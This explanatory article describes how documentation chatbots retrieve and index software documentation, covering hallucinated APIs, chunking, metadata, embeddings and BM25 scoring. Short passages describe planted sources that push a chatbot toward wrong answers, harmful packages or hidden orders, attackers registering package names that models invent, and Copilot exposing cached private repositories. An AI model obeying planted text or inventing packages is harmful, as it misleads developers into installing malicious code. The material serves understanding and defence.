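# Chatbots that answer from software documentation: how retrieval works, how far it prevents invented answers, and what outdated or planted sources can do

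## What a documentation chatbot does

A documentation chatbot is a program that answers questions about a particular piece of software. It searches text about that software, such as manuals, code and support pages, and a language model writes a reply from the results. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to reply to the text it receives; ChatGPT and Claude are well-known examples. Software companies put documentation chatbots on their help pages, and engineering departments use them to search internal wikis. Instead of reading through the manual, a developer can type a question and get back a few paragraphs, often with a command to copy.

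A language model will also answer such a question without searching, and for popular software the answer is often good. For much other software it is bad because of how the model got its information.

### Why a language model alone answers badly

A model's memory is what it learned in training. Training stops at a date called the training cutoff, and the memory does not change after that. If the developers of a library (ready-made code that other programs call) add a function a month later, the model's memory does not include it.

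A model's memory of software released before its training cutoff is muddled too, because the training text mixes code and manuals from many releases of the same library. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 29 versions of three widely used Python libraries. Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5 to 10 points lower on functions that developers had added, changed or dropped between versions than on functions that stayed the same. Telling the model which version the project used made no measurable difference, but adding the function's description from the documentation, with the function's name removed, raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. The models worked from memory without tools, so these figures don't show how well a coding assistant that can search would do.

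Private documentation was never in the training text. The ATLAS experiment at the CERN physics laboratory has about 6,000 members, and most of its technical notes, meeting records and software documentation are internal, so the companies that train commercial models cannot get them (Egan, Elliot and colleagues, 2026, *chATLAS*). Companies' own code libraries are also missing from the training text, and *Learning from Execution* (2026) reports that models perform much worse on them. *To See is Not to Master* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated private libraries by testing models on libraries too new for them to have seen. On one of these, DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, solved 30% of the programming tasks at the first attempt. With exact descriptions of every function it needed, it solved 39%, so supplying the right text helps but is not enough.

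Models also make mistakes about functions that people have written about in public, but seldom. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues explain why in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), using birthdays as an example. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work one out from the others. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, they argue, a model that has just finished the main stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The name of a rarely used setting is much the same kind of fact, but software names follow conventions, so a wrong guess looks right. *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (2024) tested models of that year and found that the less common a function was, the more often they got the call wrong or made it up.

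A *hallucination* is a fluent statement by a model that is false or unsupported. In code, *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) counts the use of libraries, functions and parameters that don't exist, and passing a function a kind of data it doesn't accept, but not syntax errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess instead of saying "I don't know" because of the tests developers use to tune and compare them. Most of these tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

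*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) tested 17 models that anyone can download. In one request, a user on a deadline wants to load settings with `dotenv-vault-lite`, described as a package from npm, the public store from which JavaScript developers install code by name. No such package exists, but 16 of the 17 models answered as if it did. DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied an install command, a usage example, a set of options and a security tip. Larger models were much better at spotting requests that are impossible in principle. The rate of made-up answers to these fell from 84% among the smallest models to 32% among the largest. For plausible packages and features that don't exist, it fell only from 88% to 61%. That makes sense, since a model can work out by reasoning that an algorithm is impossible, but it has to look up whether a package exists.

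The test is harsh because the user supplies the false name. Still, *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026), a study of model-generated Rust code, put the rate of invented package names at around 20%. In that study too, a larger open model did not do much better than a small one.

### Looking it up first

The usual remedy is *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG, which searches a collection for relevant text and gives that text to the model along with the question. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name, though others had already connected models to searchable collections. The paper's model used both what it had learned in training and a copy of Wikipedia, split into 21 million passages of 100 words each. A search component consulted these passages for every question.

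Lewis and colleagues asked the system who held each of 82 world leadership positions that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. With the 2016 Wikipedia, it named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with the 2018 Wikipedia, 68% of the 2018 leaders. With the wrong year's Wikipedia, it named only 12% of the 2016 leaders and 4% of the 2018 leaders. Replacing the collection therefore updated the system's answers without retraining the model, but an old collection produces old answers. Lewis and colleagues considered it an advantage that people could read and edit the system's second memory, which was plain text. They also warned that outside sources will probably never be entirely factual.

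### One question from start to finish

*Developing a Llama-Based Chatbot for CI/CD Question Answering* (2024) describes an early documentation chatbot that Chaudhary, Vadlamani and colleagues built at the telecommunications company Ericsson. It answers questions about the automated steps that test and release new code. An engineer might ask what has to be in place before she can add a release pipeline (a chain of these steps) to a microservice, a small program that does one job within a larger system.

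Most of the work happens before she asks. A script *collects* text from the Microsoft Teams channels where engineers discuss these matters and from the troubleshooting pages on Confluence, a company wiki. The program then *splits* the text into passages, keeping each Teams message together with its replies and cutting long wiki pages into pieces. It stores the passages in an *index*, a searchable database that held 4,985 of them in May 2024.

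A language model first rewrites the question so that it makes sense on its own, in case the engineer is following up on an earlier answer. The program then searches the index and keeps at most the three best matches. In this example, one match comes from a page on how to create a microservice release pipeline. The program removes irrelevant parts, such as the general introduction, and gives the rest to the language model with an instruction to answer only from that text. The model tells the engineer to raise the microservice to a minimum version number, register the initial version by hand in an internal tool, and follow the instructions for adding product numbers. All three points appear on the wiki page.

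Most such systems also cite their sources. The ATLAS assistant, for instance, lists the documents it retrieved in a panel beside the answer, with links to the originals so the reader can check the answer against them.

Chaudhary and colleagues tried 72 real questions and judged 44 answers correct, 19 partly correct and 9 wrong. The score is mainly of historical interest because the model was a small version of Llama 2, the only family that Ericsson's security rules allowed, and is very weak by present standards. The sequence of steps is less dated, though one large change since then is in who does the searching. In RAG in the narrow sense, as *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) calls it, the language model plays no part in retrieval. In the newer "agentic" kind, the model operates the search tools itself and can search again if the first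 results are inadequate.

### Three forms

The most visible form is the assistant on a public documentation site. LangChain, which makes tools for building programs around language models, made one for its own documentation. The first version worked much like Ericsson's, and LangChain instructed the model to link only to pages on the list it received and to admit when it was not sure. LangChain's own support engineers hardly used it. According to Bush (2025), in *Why We Rebuilt LangChain's Chatbot and What We Learned*, they preferred to read the documentation, then look for a support article on the same problem, then check what the code does. LangChain rebuilt the assistant to follow that routine, and it now fetches whole pages through search tools. When asked how to add memory to an agent (a model that uses tools over several steps), it searches for "memory", finds that the word covers two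 different features, and searches for each. Bush reports that the assistant answers most questions within 15 seconds, but does not report how many answers are right or wrong.

Other public assistants stay closer to the published text. Netlify, a web-hosting company, offers one that draws on the company's product documentation, support guides, blog and technical reference pages. It cannot give information specific to a customer's account, even if the customer supplies the site's identification number.

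Internal engineering chatbots such as Ericsson's serve readers who could not find the answers anywhere else. The ATLAS assistant, in continuous use since April 2024, is a much larger current example. In late 2025 its index covered 4,450 pages of the collaboration's old wiki, 9,982 pages from newer documentation sites, 13,824 forum threads, about 3,200 papers and notes, and 217 lectures. Egan and colleagues acknowledge that the assistant's answers can only be as good as these documents.

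In the remaining form, a service supplies documentation to a coding assistant while it writes code for a developer. One such service is Context7, from the database company Upstash. Josh (2025) writes in *Context7 MCP* that its purpose is to keep models from relying on old training data. The developer adds "use context7" to a request, and the service, as Upstash describes it, identifies the relevant library, fetches its current documentation and examples, filters them and gives them to the model. As evidence of need, Upstash offered a single example of its own choosing, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, failed to write a command for Upstash's own library even after seeing the error message. Companies also supply their own knowledge to coding assistants privately. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) reports that the internet company Yahoo condensed two decades of scattered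 engineering know-how into 87 packaged instructions for its coding assistants. With these tools, the developer may never see the passage that shaped the code, and so has less chance of noticing an error in it.

### Who writes the sources

All three forms draw on much the same kinds of text, but these kinds differ considerably in who can contribute to them. The table shows the usual arrangements, which vary by project.

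| Source | What it holds | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|
| Reference pages | A description of each function and setting, often generated from comments in the code | The project's maintainers; in open projects outsiders can propose changes, which a maintainer must accept |
| Tutorials and guides | Worked examples | The maintainers or the company's writers; on outside blogs, anyone |
| Changelogs | What changed in each release | The maintainers, though some projects assemble them from contributors' own summaries |
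| Source code and the README files beside it | The software itself and a short introduction | The maintainers, and outsiders whose changes they accept; for an add-on package, whoever published it |
| Issue threads | Reports of faults and the discussion of them | In a public project, usually anyone with a free account; in a company, its staff |
| Wikis | Instructions, notes, team pages | Usually every employee or member; on public wikis, sometimes any visitor with an account |
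| Forum answers | Questions from users and replies | Anyone who registers, or every member if the forum is internal |
| Support articles | Known problems and their solutions | The company's support staff |
| Chat messages | Questions and answers between colleagues or users | Everyone in the channel |

Sources differ most importantly in whether someone checks a text before it appears. A maintainer reads proposed changes to a reference page, but issue reports and forum replies appear without approval and are moderated afterwards, if at all. Unless the builders label passages and use the labels, the language model receives a stranger's comment and the official manual in much the same form. Builders have made different choices about which unreviewed sources to include. Ericsson indexed its engineers' chat messages, which made up most of its collection. The ATLAS team left chat out, judging it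 too unstable to serve as documentation, but included the forum, where members confirm which answer solved the problem.

### Three ways to go wrong

A wrong answer from such a system can have any of three causes. One is that the model invents an answer, even when it has been given the right passage. When an Ericsson engineer asked how to lock a resource in Jenkins, a build automation tool, the model ignored the retrieved text and made up a command. Chaudhary and colleagues traced 8 of the 28 flaws they identified to this cause, more than to any other.

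The source may be *stale*, meaning that it was once right, or is right for another version, but is now misleading. The ATLAS wiki has more than 35,000 pages, and their authors seldom revise or retire them after moving on to other work. The team therefore indexed only pages modified within the last five years. Egan and colleagues acknowledge that this is a rough filter, since some older pages are still useful and a recent edit may not have corrected anything.

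Or the source may be *hostile*, meaning that someone has written a passage so that the chatbot will find it and give a wrong answer, recommend a harmful package or carry out a hidden order. Attackers can also exploit invented answers. Dasu and colleagues note that an attacker can register a package name that models tend to make up, and a developer who follows the model's install command then installs the attacker's code.

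Comparing a chatbot's answer with the passages it retrieved will expose invented claims, but not outdated or planted sources, because the answer may repeat those faithfully. Dates and version numbers help against outdated text. They help very little against an attacker, since planted text can easily be the newest page in the index.

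## Turning documentation and code into a searchable index

A chatbot such as Ericsson's can retrieve only what its builders put into the index, in the pieces they cut it into. Mistakes at this stage are hard to fix later. If a cut separates a warning from the function it concerns, a better search will not rejoin them, and if the indexing program drops the version number, the model cannot tell old instructions from new ones.

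### Fetching pages and extracting the text

*Building Chat LangChain* (Gola, 2023) describes how LangChain indexed its documentation for the first version of its chatbot. A program read the site's sitemap, a file listing the site's pages, and downloaded each page. The API reference, which describes every function, had no useful sitemap, so another program started at its front page and followed links up to eight levels deep. The team copied the finished web pages rather than their source files, partly because software generates some of the documentation from code.

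A web page also contains menus, footers and scripts. If these stay in, many passages share the same irrelevant words and are harder to tell apart in a search. LangChain's program kept the title and the body of each article. Cleaning can also strip a table of its columns or a Python example of its indentation, which leaves a wrong version of a correct page in the index. Many builders convert everything to Markdown, a plain-text format whose simple marks for headings, lists and code preserve the structure that the next step needs. *ChunkNorris* (2026), a tool for PDFs and other documents, works this way.

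Source code needs little cleaning, but builders must decide whether to include it. LangChain tried indexing its Python code but stopped, because passages of raw code were often less useful than the explanations in the documentation. The assistant that replaced this version checks the code in a separate step.

### Cutting pages into passages

Gola gives two reasons for splitting pages. A similarity search may miss a long page because much of its text is unrelated to any one question, and the retrieved text has to fit into what the model can read at once. The first reason is now more important, because models can read far more at once than they could in 2023.

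Much depends on where the cuts fall. Here is a reference page for an invented library, Mailwren, with line numbers added:

```
 1  Mailwren 3.2 reference                      [page title]
 2  send_batch                                  [heading]
 3  Sends a list of messages in one request.
 4  Parameters                                  [sub-heading]
 5  messages: the messages to send, 500 at most.
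 6  retry: how often to try again after a failure. Default 0.
 7  If retry is above 0, give every message an id, or some may arrive twice.
 8  send_stream                                 [heading]
 9  Sends messages one at a time over an open connection.
10  Parameters                                  [sub-heading]
11  retry: how often to try again after a failure. Default 5.
```

*Fixed-length splitting* cuts the text after a set number of characters or tokens (the word fragments that language models process, about four characters each in English). With a limit of about 190 characters, the first passage covers lines 1 to 6. The second starts with the warning on line 7 and ends in the middle of line 11, so "Default 5" falls in a third. The warning is about `send_batch`, but the only function named in its passage is `send_stream`. A developer who asks why `send_batch` delivers messages twice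 may never get the warning, or may get it attached to the wrong function. Real passages are much longer (LangChain's had up to 4,000 characters), so bad cuts are rarer, but any long page will have some.

Builders usually add an *overlap*, starting each passage a little before the previous one ends. An overlap of 60 characters would repeat line 6 before line 7, putting the setting back beside its warning, but the name `send_batch` would still be missing. Overlap also enlarges the index by storing some text twice (*Reducing Redundancy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Chunk Filtering*, 2026).

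*Splitting at headings* divides a page where its author began a new topic. If the builder cuts only at the function names, lines 2 to 7 and lines 8 to 11 each form a sensible passage. Cutting at sub-headings as well produces two passages titled "Parameters", which give different defaults for `retry` and don't include the function's name. *ChunkNorris* avoids this by putting the whole chain of headings in front of each passage, which here would give "Mailwren 3.2 reference > send_stream > Parameters" for one of them. *CADDesigner* (2025), a system that writes programs for computer-aided design, cuts its function descriptions at second-level headings and adds the function's name and some keywords to each piece.

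### What the measurements favour

In *A Systematic Investigation of Document Chunking Strategies and Embedding Sensitivity*, Shaukat, Adnan and Kuhn (2026) compared 36 splitting methods on texts from six fields, including law and biology. On a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards placing relevant passages near the top, groups of paragraphs scored about 0.46 and fixed-length passages less than 0.25. But the fixed-length passages were only 100 characters long, little more than one line of text, so the result is good evidence against very short passages but not against fixed lengths in general.

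Kuehlkamp, Moreira and Rund (2026), in *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?*, made the comparison fairer by giving both kinds of passage the same average length. Splitting at section boundaries raised the score by 0.041 on Wikipedia articles and by 0.019 on research papers. A language model had identified these sections from text without headings; the original headings did slightly better on Wikipedia and no better on the papers. Adding the chain of headings to each passage raised the score by only about 0.01 more. Headings taken from other documents gave no gain or worsened the results, so the small benefit comes from the heading describing the passage correctly, not from the extra text.

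These were encyclopedia articles and papers. Mangla (2026), in *Upgrade the Retriever First*, used real software documentation and 235 questions from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. The documentation covered Laravel and Angular, two frameworks for building web applications, and YOLO, an image-recognition system. Cutting at headings scored 3.1 points higher than windows of 512 characters but 2.9 points lower than overlapping windows of 256 tokens, roughly 1,000 characters. Adding the chain of headings made no detectable difference. Mangla wrote the heading splitter, so bias in its favor is unlikely to explain the loss. The scoring may have understated the splitter's merits, though, because it measured how much of the retrieved text lay in relevant sections, which were often long, and gave no extra credit for finding the exact sentence.

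*When Is Complex Chunking Worth It?* (Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods on collections of up to 6 million documents. Having a language model write a context note for each passage, or grouping sentences by meaning, rarely beat plain windows of 512 tokens. Putting the page title in front of each passage takes almost no computation and did well in most settings. Writing the notes is slow. At 100 tokens a second, the model processed about one document every four seconds, so 10,000 pages would take about eleven hours. On software documentation, Mangla found a gain of 2.7 points from notes of this general kind, but it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests and nearly vanished with a better embedding model.

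For a documentation chatbot, passages of a few hundred tokens with the page title attached are a good starting point, and splitting at headings makes sense where the headings are good. The differences beyond that are small. Kuehlkamp and colleagues did not test whether the differences they found changed any answers, and Mangla found, using research papers, that the extra notes did not meaningfully change a small model's answers.

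### Searching small passages, supplying larger ones

Small passages suit searching because each is about one thing, but they leave out context the model needs to interpret them. Builders can therefore index small passages and store with each a pointer to a larger *parent*, such as the section or the page. When a small passage matches the question, the program gives the model the parent. For example, line 7 of the Mailwren page could be its own passage. It would closely match a question about duplicate messages, and the model would then receive the whole page, including the function names.

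*Application Of Large Language Models For The Extraction Of Information* (2025) describes a chatbot for the technical documentation of particle accelerators. In its tests, passages of 800 characters were easier to find than passages of 1,600 or 2,000, and splitting the text at paragraph breaks brought no clear gain. The chatbot also used the paragraphs before and after the match to write its answer. *Smart Content Ingestion for Generative AI Workloads* (2026) tested retrieval by parent on 180 documents and 25,050 automatically generated questions. The right parent came first for 69% of the questions and within the first ten for 93%. These figures show that retrieval by parent can work, but not how much it improves on other methods, because none were tested on the same questions.

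A riskier design is to search for the right section first and then search only inside it. Kuehlkamp and colleagues found that this did worse than searching all passages at once. On the research papers, the first step kept a section containing the answer only 17% to 20% of the time, and the second step could not search the sections that the first had dropped.

### Cutting source code

A parser can read the structure of code exactly. It turns a source file into a *syntax tree*, in which the file branches into classes and functions, functions into statements, and so on. *cAST* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cuts code along this tree. It keeps the largest branches that fit within the size limit whole, splits those that are too large, and then combines small neighbouring branches to avoid nearly empty passages.

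They give the example of a method called `compute_stats`. Fixed-length splitting cut it apart, and without the end of the method, the model guessed wrongly what it returns and wrote faulty code. In their tests, tree-based passages raised the share of relevant code found in the first five results by 0.7 to 4.3 points. On SWE-bench, a set of real faults in open-source projects, the share that Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed then rose by 0.3 to 2.7 points, depending on the search model.

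A larger comparison suggests that splitting code by its syntax tree matters less. Wu, Jahangirova and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Chunking Affect Retrieval-Augmented Code Completion?*, tested four ways of splitting code across 864 combinations of search methods, models and settings. Overlapping windows of lines came first on the main benchmark, just ahead of the syntax tree, but the tree led by about 1 point on Java code. Changing the overlap from none to 25 lines usually made less than half a point of difference. Making each function its own passage, as much common advice recommends, was the only method that did clearly worse, trailing the others by 3.6 to 5.6 points.

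Wu and colleagues suggest two reasons. Most functions are short, so ten of them leave much of the available space unused, and this method discards any code outside functions. If the Mailwren source file opens with a line that sets the limit of 500 messages, an index of functions alone will not contain that limit. Supplying 8,192 tokens of retrieved code instead of 2,048 gained up to 4.2 points, far more than any choice among the three good methods. The test used small models that completed lines of code instead of answering questions, so the results transfer only roughly to a chatbot. Splitting along the tree also requires a parser for every language, matched to the version in use, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes, while line windows need no parser.

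### Labels

A passage separated from its page loses its surrounding context, so builders store labels, or metadata, with each passage. The table lists the labels that matter most for software documentation.

| Label | What it makes possible | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Searching only the manuals of the product in question | Instructions for a product with similar function names slip in |
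| Version | Matching passages to the release that the user runs | One answer can mix settings from different releases |
| Date | Preferring recent text, or leaving out pages that nobody has revised for years | A filter like ATLAS's five-year limit becomes impossible |
| Address | Linking to the original, and replacing or removing its passages later | Readers cannot check the answer, and builders cannot find the passages of a withdrawn page |
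| Author or kind of source | Distinguishing the official manual from a stranger's comment | Both count equally |
| Access rights | Showing an internal page only to people who may open the original | The chatbot can reveal confidential text to anyone who asks |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends storing a version number and the time of indexing with each passage, so that a builder can later trace which text the model was given. Builders need to distinguish the indexing time from the date of the last edit, because only the edit date gives any hint of the page's age. A page written in 2019 and copied yesterday gets yesterday's indexing time.

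Some designs leave most of this out. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Scientific Code Understanding* (2026) describes a system that stores each documentation passage with the kind of source, the section's title and path, and the file format, but no version, date or author. That may be enough for a single copy of one program, but a chatbot that covers several releases needs more. *VersionRAG* (2025), for instance, depends on version information to match passages to the release the user asks about. Builders who later want to add a missing label have to go back to the sources, and the old page may be gone.

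### Embeddings and the vector store

An embedding model then turns each passage into a list of numbers. Shaukat and colleagues used several models, including a small one that produces 384 numbers per passage and a larger one that produces 1,024. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so a question about duplicate emails can match line 7 of the Mailwren page even though they share no words. Lists from different embedding models can't be compared, because each model arranges its numbers in its own way.

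A vector store keeps these lists with the text and the labels. Comparing a question with every list would be slow in a large collection, so most vector stores link each list to its nearest neighbours. A search follows these links to closer and closer lists until it finds none closer. This structure, called an HNSW graph, makes searching fast but removal awkward, because deleting an entry breaks the links that run through it.

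### Keeping the index in step with its sources

Documentation changes with every release, and rebuilding the whole index each time wastes work. Builders avoid this with *content hashes*, which are short codes computed from a text. Changing even one character produces a different code. The indexing program stores each passage's hash, recomputes the hashes on its next run, and skips passages whose hashes have not changed. *Structure-Exploiting Hierarchical Retrieval for Long Narrative Documents* (2026) applies this to books, so the work of updating the index depends on the size of the edit rather than the length of the book. Its index keeps old passages as a record, but searches use only those labeled as the latest.

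How much the hashes save depends on how the page is split. If someone adds a paragraph near the top of the Mailwren page, only one passage changes when the cuts are at headings, but fixed-length cuts all shift from that point on, and nearly every later passage gets a new hash. Similarly, if the chains of headings include "Mailwren 3.2", the move to 3.3 changes every passage, even where the text beneath is the same.

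Updates can also remove content from a page. If version 3.3 drops `send_stream`, no new passage replaces the old one, which stays in the index and keeps turning up in answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* therefore recommends deleting all of a page's passages whenever the page changes and then inserting the new ones.

LangChain ran its indexing job once a day and kept a record of everything written to the vector store, which let the job skip duplicates and delete old passages. A daily schedule can leave answers a day behind the documentation. The publishing system can instead trigger the job as soon as a maintainer accepts a change, which cuts the delay to seconds or minutes. It makes sense to keep the scheduled run as well, since triggers can fail and an outside wiki or forum may not offer any. Frequent runs are another reason to prefer splitting methods that take little compute.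 Caspari and colleagues warn that compute-heavy methods may make re-indexing impractical, and LangChain later complained about the burden of re-indexing.

Content hashes don't help when the builder changes the embedding model, because the old model produced every stored list of numbers. The standard procedure, as described in *When the Bill Falls* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), is to build a second index with the new model while the old index keeps serving queries, test the new index, switch to it and retire the old one.

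Some researchers have tried to avoid this work. In *Drift-Adapter*, Vejendla (2025) trained a small program to translate new questions into the old model's numbers, and reported 95% to 99% of the retrieval quality of a full rebuild. Zhao and colleagues tested such translators across many pairs of models and argued that they should be compared with the old model, since a builder whose translator can't beat it would do better not to upgrade. In one typical pair, the old model found 83% of the relevant passages and the new one 88%. The best translator achieved only 64% of the new model's result, far below the old model. Across all the pairs, a translator beat the old model only when both models came from the same family, and then by too little to matter.

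Zhao and colleagues also show that any method that ends with the old index switched off must eventually re-embed every document. Re-embedding hundreds of millions of documents takes days of computing. A documentation index is usually far smaller (ATLAS has about 31,000 documents), so its builders can simply rebuild it.

### Why deleted text can survive

An indexing job that only adds and updates pages leaves deleted pages in the index. It must also remove entries whose addresses no longer exist. Before removing anything, it should check that its crawl was complete, or a brief website outage will empty the index.

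Even a correct deletion may leave the data in place. Vector stores often mark an entry as deleted and hide it from searches without erasing it, because erasing it would disturb the links between neighbouring entries. In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) loaded 5,000 Wikipedia records into ChromaDB, a widely used vector store, and deleted 500. The ordinary interface no longer returned them, but the researchers recovered all 500 embeddings from the file on disk. FAISS, a search library, offers no deletion for this type of index. Weaviate, the store that LangChain used, took up more disk space after the deletion than before. The researchers could not read its file format, so they inferred that the data remained.

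A program trained for the purpose can partly reconstruct a text from its embedding. From the deleted embeddings of 98 biographies, Chakraborttii and colleagues recovered about a quarter of the names of people and nearly half of the places. The reconstruction failed almost completely on intensive-care notes full of doctors' shorthand. The attack requires the raw files or a backup of them, so nobody can carry it out by chatting with the assistant. Hiding an entry is therefore enough for outdated manuals, but not for passwords, personal data or confidential code. The researchers propose encrypting the embeddings and destroying the key on deletion, and they recovered nothing after doing so. An ordinary database deletion can leave the key on the disk too, so the key must be permanently erased.

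Copies elsewhere are harder to deal with because the text's owner does not control them. The AI Incident Database's *Wayback Copilot* (2025) reproduces an account by Lasso, a company that sells security products for AI systems. Lasso had briefly left one of its GitHub repositories public by mistake, then made it private, after which its page returned an error. But Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had stored a copy while it was public, and Microsoft Copilot (the general chatbot, not GitHub Copilot) supplied the repository's contents on request. ChatGPT, which also used Bing, sometimes confirmed that the repository existed but did not produce its contents.

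Lasso then listed repositories that organisations had made public at some point in 2024, picked out those no longer public, and searched for them in Bing's stored copies. It retrieved material from 20,580 repositories belonging to 16,290 organisations, including Google, IBM and Microsoft. The material included more than 300 private keys and access tokens, along with the names of over 100 internal packages. An attacker might register those names in a public store to trick the companies' own tools into installing malicious code. Lasso extracted all of this from Bing. It showed that Copilot could reach such copies but did not test Copilot on all 20,580 repositories.

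Lasso (2025) reported the problem to Microsoft in November 2024. Microsoft rated it low in severity and called the caching acceptable, but by January 2025 it had closed public access to the stored copies, though Copilot could still open them. On 14 January, Lasso used Copilot to obtain code from a repository that GitHub no longer showed. The repository belonged to a tool at the centre of Microsoft's lawsuit against people accused of bypassing the safeguards on its AI services. Lasso advised the affected organisations to cancel or replace every exposed key, which works even when copies survive.

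## Finding the passages that bear on a question

To answer a question, the chatbot searches the index. In the older design, the program scores each passage by how well it fits the question and gives the language model the *top-k*, meaning the k passages with the highest scores. Ericsson's chatbot kept at most three. The model never receives the others, so if k is 3, it can't use the fourth-ranked passage, even if that passage fits the question perfectly. The score can come from embeddings, shared words or both, and another model can then re-order the best candidates. In the newer design, an agent runs several searches of its own and opens whole pages.

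### Comparing embeddings

To search by embedding, the program turns the question into a list of numbers, using the same model that processed the passages. A list of two numbers can be drawn as an arrow from the corner of a sheet of paper to the point with those coordinates. Longer lists work the same way in more dimensions. The usual measure of closeness is *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

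```
                  q1×p1 + q2×p2 + ... + qn×pn
cos(q, p)  =  -----------------------------------
                   length of q × length of p

length of q  =  √(q1² + q2² + ... + qn²)
```

The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Dividing by the lengths means that only direction affects the result. Many builders scale every arrow to length 1 beforehand, so they only have to compute the top line of the fraction.

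Suppose a developer asks how Mailwren, the invented library from the last section, handles failed messages. The embedding of her question is (0.8, 0.6). Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Every embedding in this example has length 1, meaning the squares of its numbers add up to 1.

| Passage from | Embedding | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
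| Current manual | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 | 0.96 |
| Previous version's manual | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.6 × 0.28 | 0.936 |
| Changelog | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.8 × 0.28 + 0.6 × 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Install guide | (0, 1) | 0.8 × 0 + 0.6 × 1 | 0.60 |

A top-2 search returns both manuals. If the default number of retries changed between the versions, the model gets two contradictory passages but not the changelog entry that would explain the difference, which falls just outside the top two. The old manual would rank first if different wording turned the question's arrow toward it by only slightly more than two degrees. The score doesn't depend on a page's age, so a builder who wants only the current manual has to filter by version.

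A top-k search returns k passages even when none of them answers the question. If Mailwren cannot schedule messages, a question about scheduling still brings back the two nearest pages. Builders can set a minimum score, but they have to find it by trial because typical scores differ between embedding models.

Embeddings work well when the question and the page share no words, as in the last section's example of duplicate emails. *Semantic & agentic search*, a page in the documentation for the AI code editor Cursor, gives the example of the question "where do we handle authentication?", which leads to a file called `middleware/session.ts` that never contains the word "authentication".

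Embedding search is weak at matching exact names, because an embedding condenses a whole passage into a fixed number of values and a rare error code contributes little to them. Two pages that explain errors `MW-4012` and `MW-4021` in similar sentences will have similar embeddings, so a question about one may well retrieve the other. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025) argues that there is also a mathematical limit, because embeddings of a given length cannot represent every combination of documents that a question might call for. The paper's test is deliberately extreme and includes a great many such combinations. Embedding models that produce 1,024 to 4,096 numbers per text did poorly even on a version with only 46 documents, while BM25, the keyword method described below, scored almost perfectly. Real questions rarely require such arbitrary combinations,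 so the result shows a weakness in the method but not how often it fails in practice.

### Searching without comparing everything

The HNSW graph from the last section has layers. The top layer contains a few embeddings joined by long links, each layer below contains more, and the bottom layer contains them all. A search starts at the top, follows links toward the question's embedding until none leads closer, then drops down a layer and continues from there. At the bottom, it keeps a list of the best candidates so far and returns the closest. A longer list makes the search slower but less likely to miss a good passage.

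Approximate nearest-neighbour search can miss the passage nearest to the question. Most documentation chatbots can do without the approximation. Searching a full collection of 300,000 passages, each represented by 1,024 numbers, takes about 300 million multiplications, which a modern processor can do in a fraction of a second.

### Scoring by keywords

Keyword search ranks passages by the words they share with the question. The standard formula is BM25, which information scientists developed in the 1970s to 1990s and which remains the usual choice in search engines. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) writes it out in the form that Lucene, a widely used search library, employs:

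```
score = sum, over each word t in the question, of

                            f
   IDF(t)  ×  -------------------------------
               f + k1 × (1 − b + b × L / Lavg)

IDF(t)  =  ln( 1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5) )
```

IDF (inverse document frequency) measures how rare a word is. N is the number of passages in the index and n is the number that contain the word. Suppose the Mailwren index has 1,000 passages, of which 600 contain "messages", 20 contain "twice" and 4 contain `send_batch`. The IDF is 0.51 for "messages", 3.89 for "twice" and 5.40 for `send_batch`. A match on the function name therefore weighs more than ten times as much as a match on "messages".

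The fraction rises with f, the number of times the word occurs in the passage, but each further occurrence adds less. With the usual settings and a passage of average length, one occurrence gives 0.45, three give 0.71 and ten give 0.89, and the fraction never reaches 1. The setting k1 controls how quickly the gain levels off. As Elastic's *Practical BM25* explains, k1 is the number of occurrences at which a word reaches half of its maximum score in an average-length passage.

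L is the length of the passage and Lavg is the average length. The setting b controls how much length matters. At b = 0, length makes no difference. At b = 0.75, one occurrence in a passage twice the average length gives 0.32 instead of 0.45, because a long passage is more likely to mention a word in passing. Apache Lucene's *Class BM25Similarity* gives the defaults as k1 = 1.2 and b = 0.75. The formula has several variants. The version in *Machine Assistant with Reliable Knowledge* (2025) multiplies the numerator by k1 + 1, which raises every score by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged.

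The Mailwren passage that covers `send_batch` can be scored against the question "Why does send_batch deliver messages twice?" It contains the function name once, "messages" three times and "twice" once. If the passage is of average length, its score is 5.40 × 0.45 + 0.51 × 0.71 + 3.89 × 0.45, or about 4.6 using unrounded factors. The function name alone supplies more than half of that. A passage that repeats "messages" ten times but has none of the question's other words scores less than 0.5.

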